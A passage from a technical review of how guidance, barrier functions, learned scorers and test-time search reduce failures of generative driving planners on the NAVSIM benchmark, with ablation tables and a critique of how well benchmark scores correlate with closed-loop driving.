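At 0.1, the wrong sign would do little harm, because the network recomputes its direction at each step and compensates for the error. But at 0.5, the plan would never move away from its starting noise, and a planner that outputs noise should score close to zero, not 13.5. Perhaps the program uses the opposite sign, or applies the correction during only part of sampling.

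With the opposite sign, a strong correction would remove noise from the plan ahead of schedule. At $\lambda=0.5$, a state halfway through sampling would contain a quarter of the original noise instead of half, and the network has little training on such states. This would fit Liu and colleagues' explanation that a strong correction interferes too much with the predicted velocities. Readers can check the sign in the NAVSIM code they released in February 2026.

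Stronger corrections were harmful whether their sign was positive or negative. The best setting, 0.1, was also the weakest tested, so the velocity mechanism might be no better than no correction.

### What the constraints gained on navhard

The ablation in the GuideFlow paper and its supplement covers most combinations of the three mechanisms, and none of the runs uses a scorer to rank the finished plans.

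| Mechanisms | Ego progress | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 23.1 |
| Velocity | 80.9 | 56.9 | 41.3 | 24.5 |
| State | 81.7 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 25.1 |
| Energy | 81.1 | 53.3 | 45.3 | 25.5 |
| Velocity and state | 82.8 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 24.9 |
| Velocity and energy | 80.0 | 56.5 | 45.4 | 26.2 |
| State and energy | 79.6 | 54.9 | 47.9 | 27.1 |

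Each mechanism appears to add 1.4 to 2.4 points, and the best pair adds 4.0. However, the first row probably shows Latent TransFuser, the single-path planner on which Liu and colleagues built GuideFlow, rather than GuideFlow with its constraints switched off. Its score of 23.1 is exactly what they list for Latent TransFuser, and the corresponding rows for two other benchmarks also repeat the scores of the underlying planners. If so, the gain over the first row includes the effect of switching from a single-path planner to flow matching.

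Two other generative planners with the same image network and no constraints, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-DP, scored 24.2 and 23.8 in the same paper. If an unconstrained GuideFlow scored about the same, using one mechanism added between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and using the best pair added about three. The paper doesn't report repeated runs. Sampling noise alone gave the guided DriveWAM planner a standard deviation of 0.8 points on navhard, so the ranking of the three single mechanisms could easily change, though the gain from the best pair is more reliable.

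That gain comes entirely from the synthetic scenes, where the car starts from a shifted position. The real-scene score is slightly lower than in the first row. The sub-scores, again compared with Latent TransFuser, show where the improvement lies:

| Sub-score | Latent TransFuser | GuideFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable area, real scenes | 79.5 | 80.5 |
| Drivable area, synthetic scenes | 70.2 | 76.7 |
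| Collisions, synthetic scenes | 77.7 | 87.3 |
| Extended comfort, real scenes | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| Extended comfort, synthetic scenes | 75.9 | 44.5 |

The collision score, which reinforcement learning and guidance barely changed, improves more than road compliance does. Flow matching or the inputs may account for part of this improvement, since DiffusionDrive reaches 82.1 without constraints. The trade-off is less smooth driving, with GuideFlow failing extended comfort in more than half of the synthetic scenes.

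The effects were smaller on other benchmarks. In the Bench2Drive simulator, the best pair completed 113 of 220 routes without an infraction, compared with 110 for the planner it was built on. On ADV-nuScenes, a set of 6,115 samples from 150 staged dangerous scenarios, the collision rate fell from 1.02% to 0.73%.

The network's input matters about as much as a constraint. These versions of GuideFlow receive a driving command, such as "turn left". Replacing the command with an anchor, which describes both the destination and the path to it, raised the score from 27.1 to 29.0.

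The supplement also corrects the main paper's result that GuideFlow does much worse with fewer sampling steps. Liu and colleagues had not adjusted the mechanisms to the shorter schedules, so with ten steps, a replacement due at step 40 could never happen. After the correction, GuideFlow scores 26.6 with ten steps, instead of 21.9, and 26.9 with either 25 or 50 steps. It can therefore run much faster than at the default setting with little loss in score.

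### More progress, less safety

GuideFlow also has a control that can make driving less cautious. During training, the network receives the progress score of each human path as an extra input. At test time, an operator can set this input between 0 and 1 to ask for slower or faster driving.

Setting it to 1 raised progress from 79.6 to 82.3 but lowered the total score from 27.1 to 26.3. The score rose from 54.9 to 60.1 on real scenes, where the car starts from an ordinary position and driving further helps. It fell from 47.9 to 43.7 on synthetic scenes, where driving further hurts because the car first has to recover.

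Asking for less progress did not help. The total score was 25.6 at a setting of 0.1 and 26.8 at the best setting, 0.8, still below the version without this input. The main results table lists a progress score of 82.3 next to the total of 27.1, which doesn't match the ablation, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

### BridgeGuard's learned distance field

*BridgeGuard* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the planner frozen and trains a separate network to predict where it would be unsafe to drive. It adds this network to two planners, BridgeDrive and a variant of DiffusionDrive. Both output the shape of the path and, separately, a target speed. BridgeDrive picks an anchor and refines it with a form of diffusion that starts from the anchor instead of from noise.

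The definition of "unsafe" covers only obstacles. For an obstacle of half-length $a$ and half-width $b$, and a point at $(p_x,p_y)$ from its centre, Qiu and colleagues compute

$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{p_x}{a}\right)^8+\left(\frac{p_y}{b}\right)^8-1,\qquad \ell=\max\big(0,\;\arctan(-\Gamma)\big)$$

The eighth powers give a rectangle with rounded corners. The violation $\ell$ is positive inside the rectangle and zero outside it. A small network, DistanceFieldNet, learns to predict $\ell$ for any position and any time within the next half second from the frozen planner's bird's-eye-view features. Training compares both the predicted values and their slopes with the true ones, so that the slopes are useful.

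Human-driven paths rarely run through other vehicles, so training on them would teach this network little about unsafe places. Qiu and colleagues therefore sample training points from anchors, some of which cross obstacles. They predict the obstacles' future positions by assuming constant velocity.

At each denoising step, BridgeGuard fits a smooth curve to the clean estimate:

$$y=\eta_1x+\eta_2x^2+\eta_4x^4$$

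Here $x$ is the distance ahead and $y$ the distance to the side. The method then adjusts the three coefficients in the direction that lowers the predicted violation, reads new points off the curve and returns them to the sampler. A correction can't put a kink in the path, as projection could. But each correction moves the whole path. If only the $x^2$ term changes, a 30 cm shift at 5 m ahead means a 1.2 m shift at 10 m. The violation has no term for the road edge, so a correction can push the far end over a kerb.

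BridgeGuard's constraint gets stronger as denoising proceeds. Its weight is $\gamma(t)=1/(t+\varepsilon)$, where $t$ now runs from the noisy start down to 0 at the finished plan and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. GuidedWAM instead turns off its guidance near the end so the planner can smooth out distortions. BridgeGuard can keep applying its constraint because its curves are already smooth.

### What BridgeGuard gained in simulation

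Qiu and colleagues tested BridgeGuard on Bench2Drive, where the car drives short simulated routes. The number of completed routes is calculated from the success rates.

| Base planner | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Routes completed, of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive variant | 80.79 → 90.46 | 58.18 → 74.09 | 128 → 163 |
| BridgeDrive | 87.99 → 90.88 | 74.99 → 76.36 | 165 → 168 |
| BridgeDrive, trained on LEAD data | 96.34 → 96.76 | 89.25 → 89.78 | 196 → 198 |

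The DiffusionDrive variant completed 35 more routes with the correction, a large gain that is hard to attribute to chance. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it had more room to improve because it started with more collisions. The corrected variant performs almost as well as BridgeDrive.

The gain for BridgeDrive is less clear. In a separate comparison with the same number of training points, BridgeGuard averaged a driving score of 90.96 (spread 0.34) and a success rate of 75.23% (spread 0.96). The driving score is well above BridgeDrive's 87.99, but the success rate is only 0.24 points above BridgeDrive's 74.99%, a difference of about half a route. On LEAD, a better training set, both gains are about as large as the spread between runs.

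A poorly designed correction can lower the success rate. When DistanceFieldNet learned only from points on expert paths, the average success rate was 70.23%, almost five points below BridgeDrive without any correction. With a simpler curve that omitted the $x^4$ term, the rate was 73.18%, still below uncorrected BridgeDrive. Qiu and colleagues did not test the correction with a constant weight or without the curve, so it is unknown how much the varying weight and the curve each contribute.

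BridgeGuard also keeps the planner's target speed fixed, so its corrections can steer the car around an obstacle but can't make it brake. Only the frozen planner can do that, perhaps in a later plan after the correction has changed the car's path.

### What does the guarantee cover?

*Lyapunov Guidance* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing ways of guiding flow models as heuristic and without explicit guarantees of stability. Qiu and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions, the finished plan lies in the safe set with probability 1, but they state that the proof doesn't directly extend to the learned field or to a sampler with discrete steps. As actually run, BridgeGuard doesn't fully meet the proof's conditions.

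| Condition in the proof | BridgeGuard in practice |
|---|---|
| At every noise level, the average violation is no larger than the average squared slope of the violation | The slope almost vanishes deep inside an obstacle |
| The violation function is the same at every noise level | Holds |
| The slope and curvature of the violation are bounded | The slope jumps abruptly at the obstacle's edge |
| Near the end, the planner's own pull grows more slowly than $1/t$ | Fails if the network insists on an unsafe path |
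| Near the end, the weight $\gamma$ is at least $\kappa/t$ for some $\kappa>0$ | The weight stops growing at $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All terms are well behaved before the end | No obvious problem |

The first condition ensures that an unsafe plan receives a correction. For an obstacle 2 m wide, the violation 10 cm inside its side is 0.52 and the slope is 2.9 per metre, so the squared slope is easily large enough. At 50 cm inside, the violation is 0.78, but the slope is only 0.03 per metre, about a ninetieth as strong. The correction is therefore weakest for paths that run through the middle of a vehicle. The condition applies only to averages, so it can still hold if few noisy plans lie that deep. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the weak slope as a main limitation.

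At the side of the same obstacle, the slope changes from 8 per metre just inside to zero just outside, so the curvature there is unbounded. Slightly rounding the edge would remove this problem.

The condition on $\gamma$ makes the push dominate at the end of generation. If the push alone acted on the violation, a weight of $\kappa/t$ would shrink it in proportion to $t^\kappa$, so it would reach zero at $t=0$. With a weight of $1/(t+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a violation present at $t=1$ would shrink to about 1% of its size by $t=0$. That would be good enough in practice, but it no longer guarantees that the violation is eliminated.

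The limit on the planner's pull matters more. Suppose the network's clean estimate stays 20 cm inside an obstacle, however the sampler moves the noisy plan. The network then pulls the plan inwards with a strength proportional to $1/t$. Take a simple penalty whose outward push is $\kappa/t$ times the depth. The two balance at a depth of

$$\frac{20\text{ cm}}{1+\kappa}$$

which is 10 cm for $\kappa=1$ and 2 cm for $\kappa=9$. The plan ends in a collision even with infinitely small steps. The proof excludes this case by assumption, yet a network that is confidently wrong is one of the main reasons for wanting a guarantee.

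### Samplers that enforce the constraint at every step

A control barrier function deals with the stubborn network differently. Qiu and colleagues mention SafeFlowMatcher as a flow planner that uses one. In its usual form, the method starts from a function $h(x)$ that is positive for safe plans and negative for unsafe ones. The sampler then uses the velocity $u$ that is closest to the network's own among those that satisfy

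$$\nabla h(x)\cdot u\;\ge\;-\alpha(t)\,h(x)$$

This condition limits how fast a safe plan may approach the boundary. For an unsafe plan, the right-hand side is positive, so the plan must move towards safety at a minimum rate. With flow-matching time $t$ running from 0 to 1 and $\alpha(t)=\kappa/(1-t)$, any violation shrinks at least as fast as $(1-t)^\kappa$ and reaches zero by $t=1$.

Guidance adds a correction of a chosen size, whereas this rule makes the correction large enough to cancel the network's motion towards the obstacle. The network that favours a path 20 cm inside an obstacle would then no longer produce that path. The rule assumes that a suitable velocity exists, but $h$ may have no slope at the exact centre of an obstacle, and two constraints may require opposite motions.

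The proof also fails for coarse steps, because the rule constrains the velocity only at the start of each step. Suppose a waypoint must stay inside a circular paved area with a radius of 10 m and lies on its edge. A velocity along the edge satisfies the rule, but a one-metre step in that direction ends 5 cm outside the circle, since $\sqrt{10^2+1^2}=10.05$. Splitting the move into ten steps of 10 cm reduces the total error to about 5 mm, which a safety margin or a final projection can absorb. The smaller steps require more passes through the network, and a margin makes the plans slightly more cautious.

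Other methods keep every sample strictly within the constraints, but *Gauge Flow Matching* notes that existing ones either handle only a limited range of constraints or add a lot of computation. Driving is hard for many of these methods because the set of safe plans isn't convex, so a mixture of two safe plans may be unsafe, as in the stopped van example.

Even a perfect sampler can only keep the plan out of areas that the perception system marks as unsafe. If DistanceFieldNet misses a cyclist, the predicted violation is zero, the correction does nothing and the plan counts as safe. If a van is 30 cm wider than estimated, a plan can satisfy the constraint exactly and still hit the van. Barrier methods have the same weakness because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, they need sufficiently accurate estimates of the scene's geometry.

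The constraints that define BridgeGuard's safe set also omit much of what a driver would consider necessary for safety. They cover only the next half second, in which a car at 36 km/h travels 5 m, but a car braking at 6 m/s² from that speed needs 8.3 m to stop. They also test whether points on the path enter an obstacle, using the obstacle's length and width but not the car's, and the training labels add no margin. A car 2 m wide whose centre passes 20 cm from the side of a van satisfies all of these constraints even though its body overlaps the van by 80 cm.

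## What does choosing among several candidate plans gain and cost?

A generative planner can sample many plans for the same scene, so another way to avoid failures is to choose well among those plans without changing the sampler. DriveSafer used the benchmark's own map to choose. Most other systems use a learned scorer, a network that takes the camera images and a finished candidate plan and predicts the plan's benchmark score.

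### How a network learns to grade plans

A scorer needs many graded plans for each training scene. Engineers usually start from a large fixed set of typical paths, called a vocabulary, and run each path through the benchmark's simulator in every scene. With 16,384 paths and navtrain's 103,000 scenes, that is about 1.7 billion simulated drives. Each drive gives path $j$ a label $y_j^{(m)}$ on every sub-score $m$, such as 0 or 1 for staying within the drivable area.

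Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveSuprim*, write out a typical network. It encodes each candidate as a list of numbers, combines these with features from the images, and passes the result $g_j$ to a separate output layer for each sub-score:

$$s_j^{(m)}=\text{sigmoid}\big(\text{head}^{(m)}(g_j)\big),\qquad \mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imi}}+\sum_{m,j}\text{BCE}\big(s_j^{(m)},\,y_j^{(m)}\big)$$

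The first loss term trains the network to predict how close each path is to the human's. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which DiffusionDrive's loss also uses. If a plan leaves the road, the loss is 4.6 when the network predicted a 99% chance of staying on the road, and 0.9 when it predicted 60%.

Only the training labels use the map and the recorded traffic, so the network needs no map while driving. The network also learns the benchmark's flaws, just as planners trained on the PDMS do.

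The simplest way to combine the predictions is to put them into the benchmark's own formula. Here are two invented candidates, with the PDMS as the formula:

| Candidate | NC | DAC | Progress | TTC | Comfort | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Slower | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.87 |

At 80% progress with everything else near perfect, cutting the risk of a zero score by one percentage point raises the expected score as much as gaining about 2.2 points of progress under the PDMS and 3 under the EPDMS. A scorer will therefore tend to choose a slow plan when its safety prediction for a fast one is uncertain.

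### GTRS

GTRS, the winner of the 2025 NAVSIM v2 challenge, combines a diffusion planner with a learned scorer. In *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed paths are too coarse for fine corrections, while training a scorer on only a few generated plans covers too narrow a range of driving. They train one version of the scorer, GTRS-Dense, on 16,384 fixed paths, leaving out a random half in each training batch. At test time, it scores 8,192 fixed paths plus 100 plans from the diffusion model that were not in its training data.

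| Candidates on navhard | Choice | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 generated plans | Random | 25.6 |
| 100 generated plans | Scorer | 36.7 |
| 16,384 fixed paths | Scorer | 39.7 |
| 16,384 fixed paths and 100 generated plans | Scorer | 40.8 |
| 8,192 fixed paths and 100 generated plans | Scorer | 42.0 |
| The same, with half the paths hidden in training | Scorer | 43.4 |

When the candidates are only the generated plans, choosing with the scorer instead of at random raises the score by 11.1 points. Not all of this gain comes from comparing candidates, because the scorer uses a different image network from the generator's. A stronger image network improves scores considerably by itself. GTRS-Dense scores 41.7, 43.4 or 45.3 depending on which of three image networks it uses, and an ensemble of six scorers reaches 49.4.

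The fixed paths alone give a better result than the generated plans alone, and adding the generated plans to them gains only 1.1 points. More choice is not always better, since removing half of the fixed paths then helps. The score falls from 77.4 to 71.8 on real scenes but rises from 52.7 to 57.3 on synthetic ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the smaller set generalizes better to unfamiliar images. It also gives the scorer fewer bad paths to score too highly.

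### DriveSuprim and the near misses

Most paths in a vocabulary are obviously wrong for any given scene, so much of a scorer's training goes to learning to reject them. DriveSuprim therefore scores paths in two stages. It first ranks the whole vocabulary, then passes the best few paths to a second set of layers that trains only on these harder choices.

It also softens the drivable-area labels, which jump from 1 to 0 at the road edge although plans a centimetre either side of it look the same to a camera. DriveSuprim moves each label towards the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the network, the teacher, by at most $\delta$:

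$$\hat y=y+\text{clip}\big(s_{\text{teacher}}-y,\;-\delta,\;\delta\big)$$

If $\delta$ were 0.15, for example, a plan that fails by a centimetre and has a teacher score of 0.6 would get the label 0.15, while an obvious failure with a teacher score of 0.02 would keep 0.02 as its label.

Turns are another weakness, because only 8% of the human paths in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees. DriveSuprim shifts and crops the camera images as if the car were pointing in another direction and rotates the human's path to match. It scores 93.5 on navtest.

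Yao and colleagues also measured how much better a perfect choice would be. They used the true score to pick the best of a scorer's highest-ranked candidates on navtest.

| Candidates considered | NC | DAC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 86.5 | 91.9 |
| Top 4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 89.6 | 94.5 |
| Top 16 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Top 256 | 100 | 100 | 97.1 | 98.7 |

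The scorer's top-ranked plan leaves the road in about 158 scenes, while the best of its top four plans does so in about 49. So in roughly 110 scenes, the top four included a plan that stayed on the road, but the scorer ranked a plan that left the road above it.

### GuideFlow with and without a scorer

GuideFlow's score on navhard rises from 27.1 to 43.0 when a scorer picks the final plan. In the same table, Liu and colleagues list another scorer-based planner as DriveSuprim. Its sub-scores are identical to those Li and colleagues published for GTRS-Aug. GTRS-Aug is the second version of their scorer and uses DriveSuprim's rotated images, second round of grading and soft labels.

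| Navhard result | GuideFlow | GuideFlow with scorer | GTRS-Aug alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 27.1 | 43.0 | 42.1 |
| Drivable area, real scenes | 80.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Drivable area, synthetic scenes | 76.7 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Collisions, real scenes | 96.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| Collisions, synthetic scenes | 87.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 |
| Progress, real scenes | 82.3 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Progress, synthetic scenes | 84.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
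| Extended comfort, real scenes | 67.8 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Extended comfort, synthetic scenes | 44.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 |

With the scorer, the share of real scenes in which the car leaves the road falls from 19.5% to 4.5%. Progress drops by 6.3 points, or by 3.6 if the 79.6 in GuideFlow's ablation is the right starting value. Extended comfort also drops on real scenes, perhaps because a scorer that chooses afresh in each frame can switch to a quite different candidate, but comfort improves on synthetic scenes.

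Not all of the 15.9 points come from choosing among GuideFlow's plans. The scorer uses a larger image network, V2-99, than GuideFlow's ResNet34. In GTRS, V2-99 receives images with four times as many pixels as Latent TransFuser, GuideFlow's base planner, normally gets. The scorer was also trained on the benchmark's sub-scores, while GuideFlow learned mostly from human driving paths.

In the last two columns, the combined system's scores are also suspiciously close to GTRS-Aug's, with every sub-score within two points and the total only 0.9 higher. Liu and colleagues say they used GTRS-Dense, but GTRS-Dense with the same image network makes much less progress (72.8 and 69.5). The most likely explanation is that GTRS-Aug did the scoring and mostly chose paths from its own vocabulary, so GuideFlow's generator contributed little to the 43.0.

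The loss of progress also depends on the scoring strategy used at test time. With a different strategy, the combined system scored 46.7. Progress on real scenes recovered to 81.4 and drivable-area compliance rose to 97.1, but extended comfort fell to 34.2.

### Searching for plans that are not on the list

Choosing among candidate plans can't produce a good plan if every candidate is poor. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* introduces TOAD, which uses the scorer to search for better candidates while keeping both the planner and the scorer frozen.

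TOAD describes a plan by its controls $u$, an acceleration and a turning rate for each of the eight steps, so that every plan it tries is one a car could drive. It starts from the planner's own choice and draws 64 random variations. It scores them, keeps the best eight, and draws the next 64 around the average of those eight, with a spread that matches theirs. This is the cross-entropy method. TOAD runs five rounds for planners that generate their candidates and 100 for those with a fixed vocabulary. The quantity it maximizes is

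$$J(u)=S(u)-\lambda_a\,\|u-u_{\text{base}}\|^2-\lambda_c\,C_{\text{comf}}(u)$$

where $S$ is the scorer's grade, the second term keeps the search near the original controls $u_{\text{base}}$, and the third penalizes harsh driving. At the end, TOAD compares the result with the original plan and outputs whichever the scorer and the comfort term favour.

The scorer comes from DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*. TOAD improved all six planners tested on navhard:

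| Planner | EPDMS | Off the road, synthetic (%) | Collision score, synthetic | Progress, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 → 49.8 | 16.8 → 9.0 | 83.6 → 93.0 | 85.4 → 78.4 |
| RAP-DINO | 39.6 → 49.0 | 16.1 → 10.3 | 83.2 → 89.9 | 86.9 → 81.4 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 → 49.7 | 17.5 → 9.9 | 85.2 → 91.4 | 85.2 → 80.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 45.4 → 51.7 | 11.2 → 8.5 | 88.1 → 91.2 | 80.8 → 75.7 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 → 49.2 | 9.6 → 9.8 | 91.1 → 92.3 | 63.6 → 67.8 |
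| DrivoR | 54.6 → 56.3 | 8.4 → 6.0 | 92.3 → 93.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 |

(GTRS-Aug starts at 45.4 here and at 42.1 in the GuideFlow comparison with almost the same sub-scores, so the two tables probably come from different versions of the benchmark.)

Unlike guidance, the search also reduces collisions, perhaps because it can try braking much harder.

On navtest, TOAD raised DiffusionDrive's score from 88.1 to 92.2. Without using a map, it cut road departures from about 460 scenes to about 160, almost as few as DriveSafer's 154. The collision score rose from 98.2 to 99.0, compared with 98.3 for DriveSafer.

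DrivoR on its own scores 94.6 on navtest and 54.6 on navhard, and none of the other planners reaches either score even with TOAD. Anyone who has DrivoR's scorer also has DrivoR, and would do better to use it as the planner. The weaker planners' gains largely measure how much better DrivoR is at evaluating plans. DrivoR's own gains, 1.7 points on navhard and 0.1 on navtest, are a fairer measure of what search adds. Rao and colleagues reran TOAD on navhard and found gains of 3.5 to 13.8 points for the other five planners and 1.1 for DrivoR.

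On a data-centre graphics card, the search takes 1.9 milliseconds for five rounds and 20.4 milliseconds for a hundred. A planner that uses another model's scorer must also run that scorer's image network, which takes about 100 milliseconds. DrivoR has already computed those image features, so the search adds little to its running time.

### When search finds the scorer's mistakes

A search that maximizes a predicted grade will find good plans, but also bad plans that the scorer overrates. With a different scorer, taken from GTRS-Aug, re-ranking DrivoR's existing candidates lowered the navhard score from 54.6 to 38.2, and searching with TOAD lowered it to 24.7.

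*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* attributes the failures to training the scorer on a fixed vocabulary of plans, which gives it no examples of plans outside that vocabulary. A denser vocabulary does not seem to be enough. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) builds a very large one by combining a small set of paths with a small set of speed profiles, yet searching with its scorer lowered DrivoR's score to 40.1. DrivoR's own scorer learned from plans that a network generated during training, which may be why searching with it works better. Stopping early when the scorer's confidence drops, and accepting a new plan only if the planner's own scorer agrees, brought the two failed searches back to 54.2 and 54.8. These checks prevent the drop but give little or no gain over DrivoR's 54.6.

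Even DrivoR's scorer makes errors that the search can exploit. iPad's results peaked after five rounds of search and then declined, although the scorer's grades should have kept improving. Removing the pull towards the original plan lowered results by more than four points for both iPad and DrivoR.

The risk that a scorer will choose an unsafe plan grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives top marks to one unsafe plan in a thousand, independently each time. The chance of at least one such mistake is 6% among 64 unsafe candidates and 64% among 1,024. Rao and colleagues found a consistent pattern when they enlarged the candidate pools of six planners. Adding 960 candidates to the top 64 raised the best available score on navtest by 0.2 to 1.5 points, but lowered the score of the plan chosen by a single scorer by 1.5 to 1.9. Requiring a second scorer to agree recovered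 1.5 to 2.3 points, roughly cancelling the loss.

Their own system, DriveTTO, searches more widely than TOAD and accepts most changes only if two scorers expect an improvement. Rao and colleagues also count the failures it introduces, averaged over three runs on navtest:

| Version | Rescued | Introduced | Zeros left | Scenes losing over 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | | | 198 | |
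| Plain cross-entropy search | 17 | 1 | 183 | 11 |
| DriveTTO | 102 | 41 | 137 | 118 |
| DriveTTO, extra check at the start | 52 | 16 | 163 | 52 |
| DriveTTO, check only at the end | 11 | 3 | 191 | 21 |

The full version removes the most failures but introduces two new ones for every five it removes. Plain search introduces far fewer but leaves most of the original failures in place. DriveTTO also takes a median of 1.31 seconds per plan, during which a car at 36 km/h travels 13 metres. There is no count of new zero scores for TOAD, but on three planners it lowered the score by more than 10 points in 2 to 4% of navtest scenes and 5 to 17% of navhard scenes.

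### When no candidate is safe

On navtest, a large vocabulary nearly always contains a passing plan. In Yao and colleagues' study, the best of the top 256 plans had full marks on both gates, so the remaining failures came from choosing the wrong plan. But Rao and colleagues found that keeping only the top 64 paths lowered the best available score by 6.0 points for ZTRS, 3.5 for GTRS and 3.2 for Hydra-MDP.

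Generative planners are more at risk of producing only bad candidates, because their samples can be nearly identical. If the network's estimate of the kerb's position is wrong, a hundred samples may all cross it. A scorer that picks the candidate with the highest grade will then output the least bad of them. An engineer could add a few braking paths to every list, or make the car brake whenever the highest grade is low, but the second rule works only if the scorer gives all the bad candidates low grades.

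### Safety bought with slowness

Learned scorers don't always favour slow driving. On navtest, DriveSuprim and DrivoR average 91.3 and 91.6 for progress, above the human drivers' 87.5. But DrivoR's progress falls to 75.4 on navhard's real scenes. DiffusionDrive, which doesn't predict safety, shows no such drop, with 82.2 on navtest and 84.0 on navhard's real scenes after retraining. One would expect this from the scoring formula, since a scorer is less sure of its predictions in harder scenes and slower plans look safer. However, part of DrivoR's drop may come from its use of separately trained versions for the two benchmarks.

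*DriveVLA-M0* reports an even larger drop with a different kind of system. Before deployment, its developers run the planner on recorded scenes and store those where it scores badly, along with the human driver's path. On the road, the system retrieves stored scenes with similar road layouts or traffic and briefly trains a few small added layers on them before it plans. It then generates several candidate plans and picks one with a learned scorer, so it is also partly a selection system.

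It adopts its vision-language model from ReCogDrive, which makes ReCogDrive a useful comparison. Su and colleagues list both on navhard:

| Planner | EPDMS | Off the road, real / synthetic (%) | Progress, real / synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 25.7 | 21.1 / 35.0 | 82.6 / 85.2 |
| DriveVLA-M0 | 47.0 | 3.8 / 10.5 | 73.8 / 65.5 |

On the benchmark, this is a very good trade. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16, so losing 19.7 points of progress lowers a scene's score by at most 6.2 points, whereas leaving the road reduces it to zero. It is unclear from the comparison whether the memory or the scorer made the car slower.

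Shorter plans also prevent some road departures by themselves, because the sideways offset from an error in curvature grows with the square of the distance driven. GuideFlow's plans became about 8% shorter with the scorer, which would shrink these offsets by about 15%, far too little to explain why road departures fell by three quarters. DriveVLA-M0's plans on synthetic scenes were 23% shorter than ReCogDrive's, which would shrink the offsets by 41%, so slower driving could explain much more of its improvement.

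A planner can score high on navhard without driving slowly. DriveFuture, another camera-based planner, scores 55.5, with progress of 85.7 on real scenes and 84.6 on synthetic ones. It leaves the road in 0.2% of the real scenes and 12.5% of the synthetic ones. Its rate on synthetic scenes is slightly higher than DriveVLA-M0's.

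## Do fewer failures on NAVSIM mean safer driving?

Fewer failures on NAVSIM mean safer driving to some extent. Across planners of very different quality, higher NAVSIM scores correlate with better driving in simulators where the car's mistakes affect what happens next. The correlation is much weaker among the best planners, and the main studies of it compare average scores, so they are weak evidence about failure counts.

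### What a four-second test leaves out

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies NAVSIM v1 as open-loop evaluation because the planner makes only one plan per navtest scene and so gets no feedback from its own actions. Navhard is closer to a closed-loop test, but its views are rendered in advance and never show the scene from exactly where the planner's first plan took it.

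The replayed traffic on navtest turns some harmless plans into collisions, and it can also let dangerous plans pass. For example, a plan that cuts in just ahead of another car can pass, although in reality that car might brake suddenly or swerve.

The test also gives errors no time to build up. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured this build-up for garage, a planner descended from Transfuser. When garage was placed at positions from a human's drive through a junction, the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2 to 3% of frames. The share was 12% when garage planned from the positions its own driving had led to.

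### Why a 3% failure rate is not a crash rate

DriveSafer scores zero in 340 of 12,146 navtest scenes, or 2.8%. This rate can't be converted directly into failures per hour of driving. Applying it to the 900 four-second stretches in an hour gives 25 failures, but that calculation has several flaws.

Navtest leaves out the easy driving. The recordings behind NAVSIM last 120 hours at two frames a second, about 864,000 frames, and navtrain and navtest together use about 115,000 of them. If DriveSafer passed every frame that was left out, its failure rate over all frames would be about 0.4%, or about 29 failures an hour.

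Even that would not be a count of crashes. Frames are half a second apart and each plan lasts four seconds, so one awkward kerb can make up to eight consecutive plans fail. A real car would replan before it reached many of these kerbs, but it would also have to recover from its own earlier errors, so it could fail where the benchmark shows a pass. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them well enough to convert a benchmark failure rate into a crash rate.

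### The correlation studies behind NAVSIM

The NAVSIM paper compares the PDMS with closed-loop scores from nuPlan, a simulator in which the planner replans ten times a second for 15 seconds. Dauner and colleagues ran 151 planners, 37 rule-based and 114 learned, on 396 scenes selected in the same way as navtest. The PDMS tracked the closed-loop score better than nuPlan's older open-loop score did, which measures distance from the human driver's path. This held overall and within each of the five types of planner.

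The agreement was better over a four-second closed-loop drive than over a 15-second one, as one would expect if errors build up. This suggests that the PDMS would predict less about a drive of several minutes. Letting the other vehicles react in the closed-loop test made little difference.

Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise for the two-stage test with 83 planners, 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones. (Tian and colleagues give the same scene counts for navhard, so they may have used this smaller set.) The closed-loop drives lasted eight seconds. The two-stage score had a linear correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage, so it accounted for about 80% of the variation between planners instead of 70%. The 0.89 may be slightly too high, because Cao and colleagues chose the weighting of the synthetic scenes and the rule for combining the stages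 partly by checking which gave the highest correlation.

All the planners in both studies received the true map and the true positions of other road users, because nuPlan does not simulate cameras. None of them could misjudge a kerb in an image. The planners were also very unequal, from ones that hold a constant speed to PDM-Closed, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. If a narrower group has $k$ times the spread and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation $r$ becomes

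$$r'=\frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

For planners whose scores have a fifth of the original spread, the published correlation of 0.89 falls to 0.36. Recent camera-based planners often differ by only a few points, so the published correlation is little help in judging which of two good planners drives better.

Both studies also correlate only average scores, so they don't show that a planner with fewer zero scores on NAVSIM fails less often in closed loop.

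### Bench2Drive

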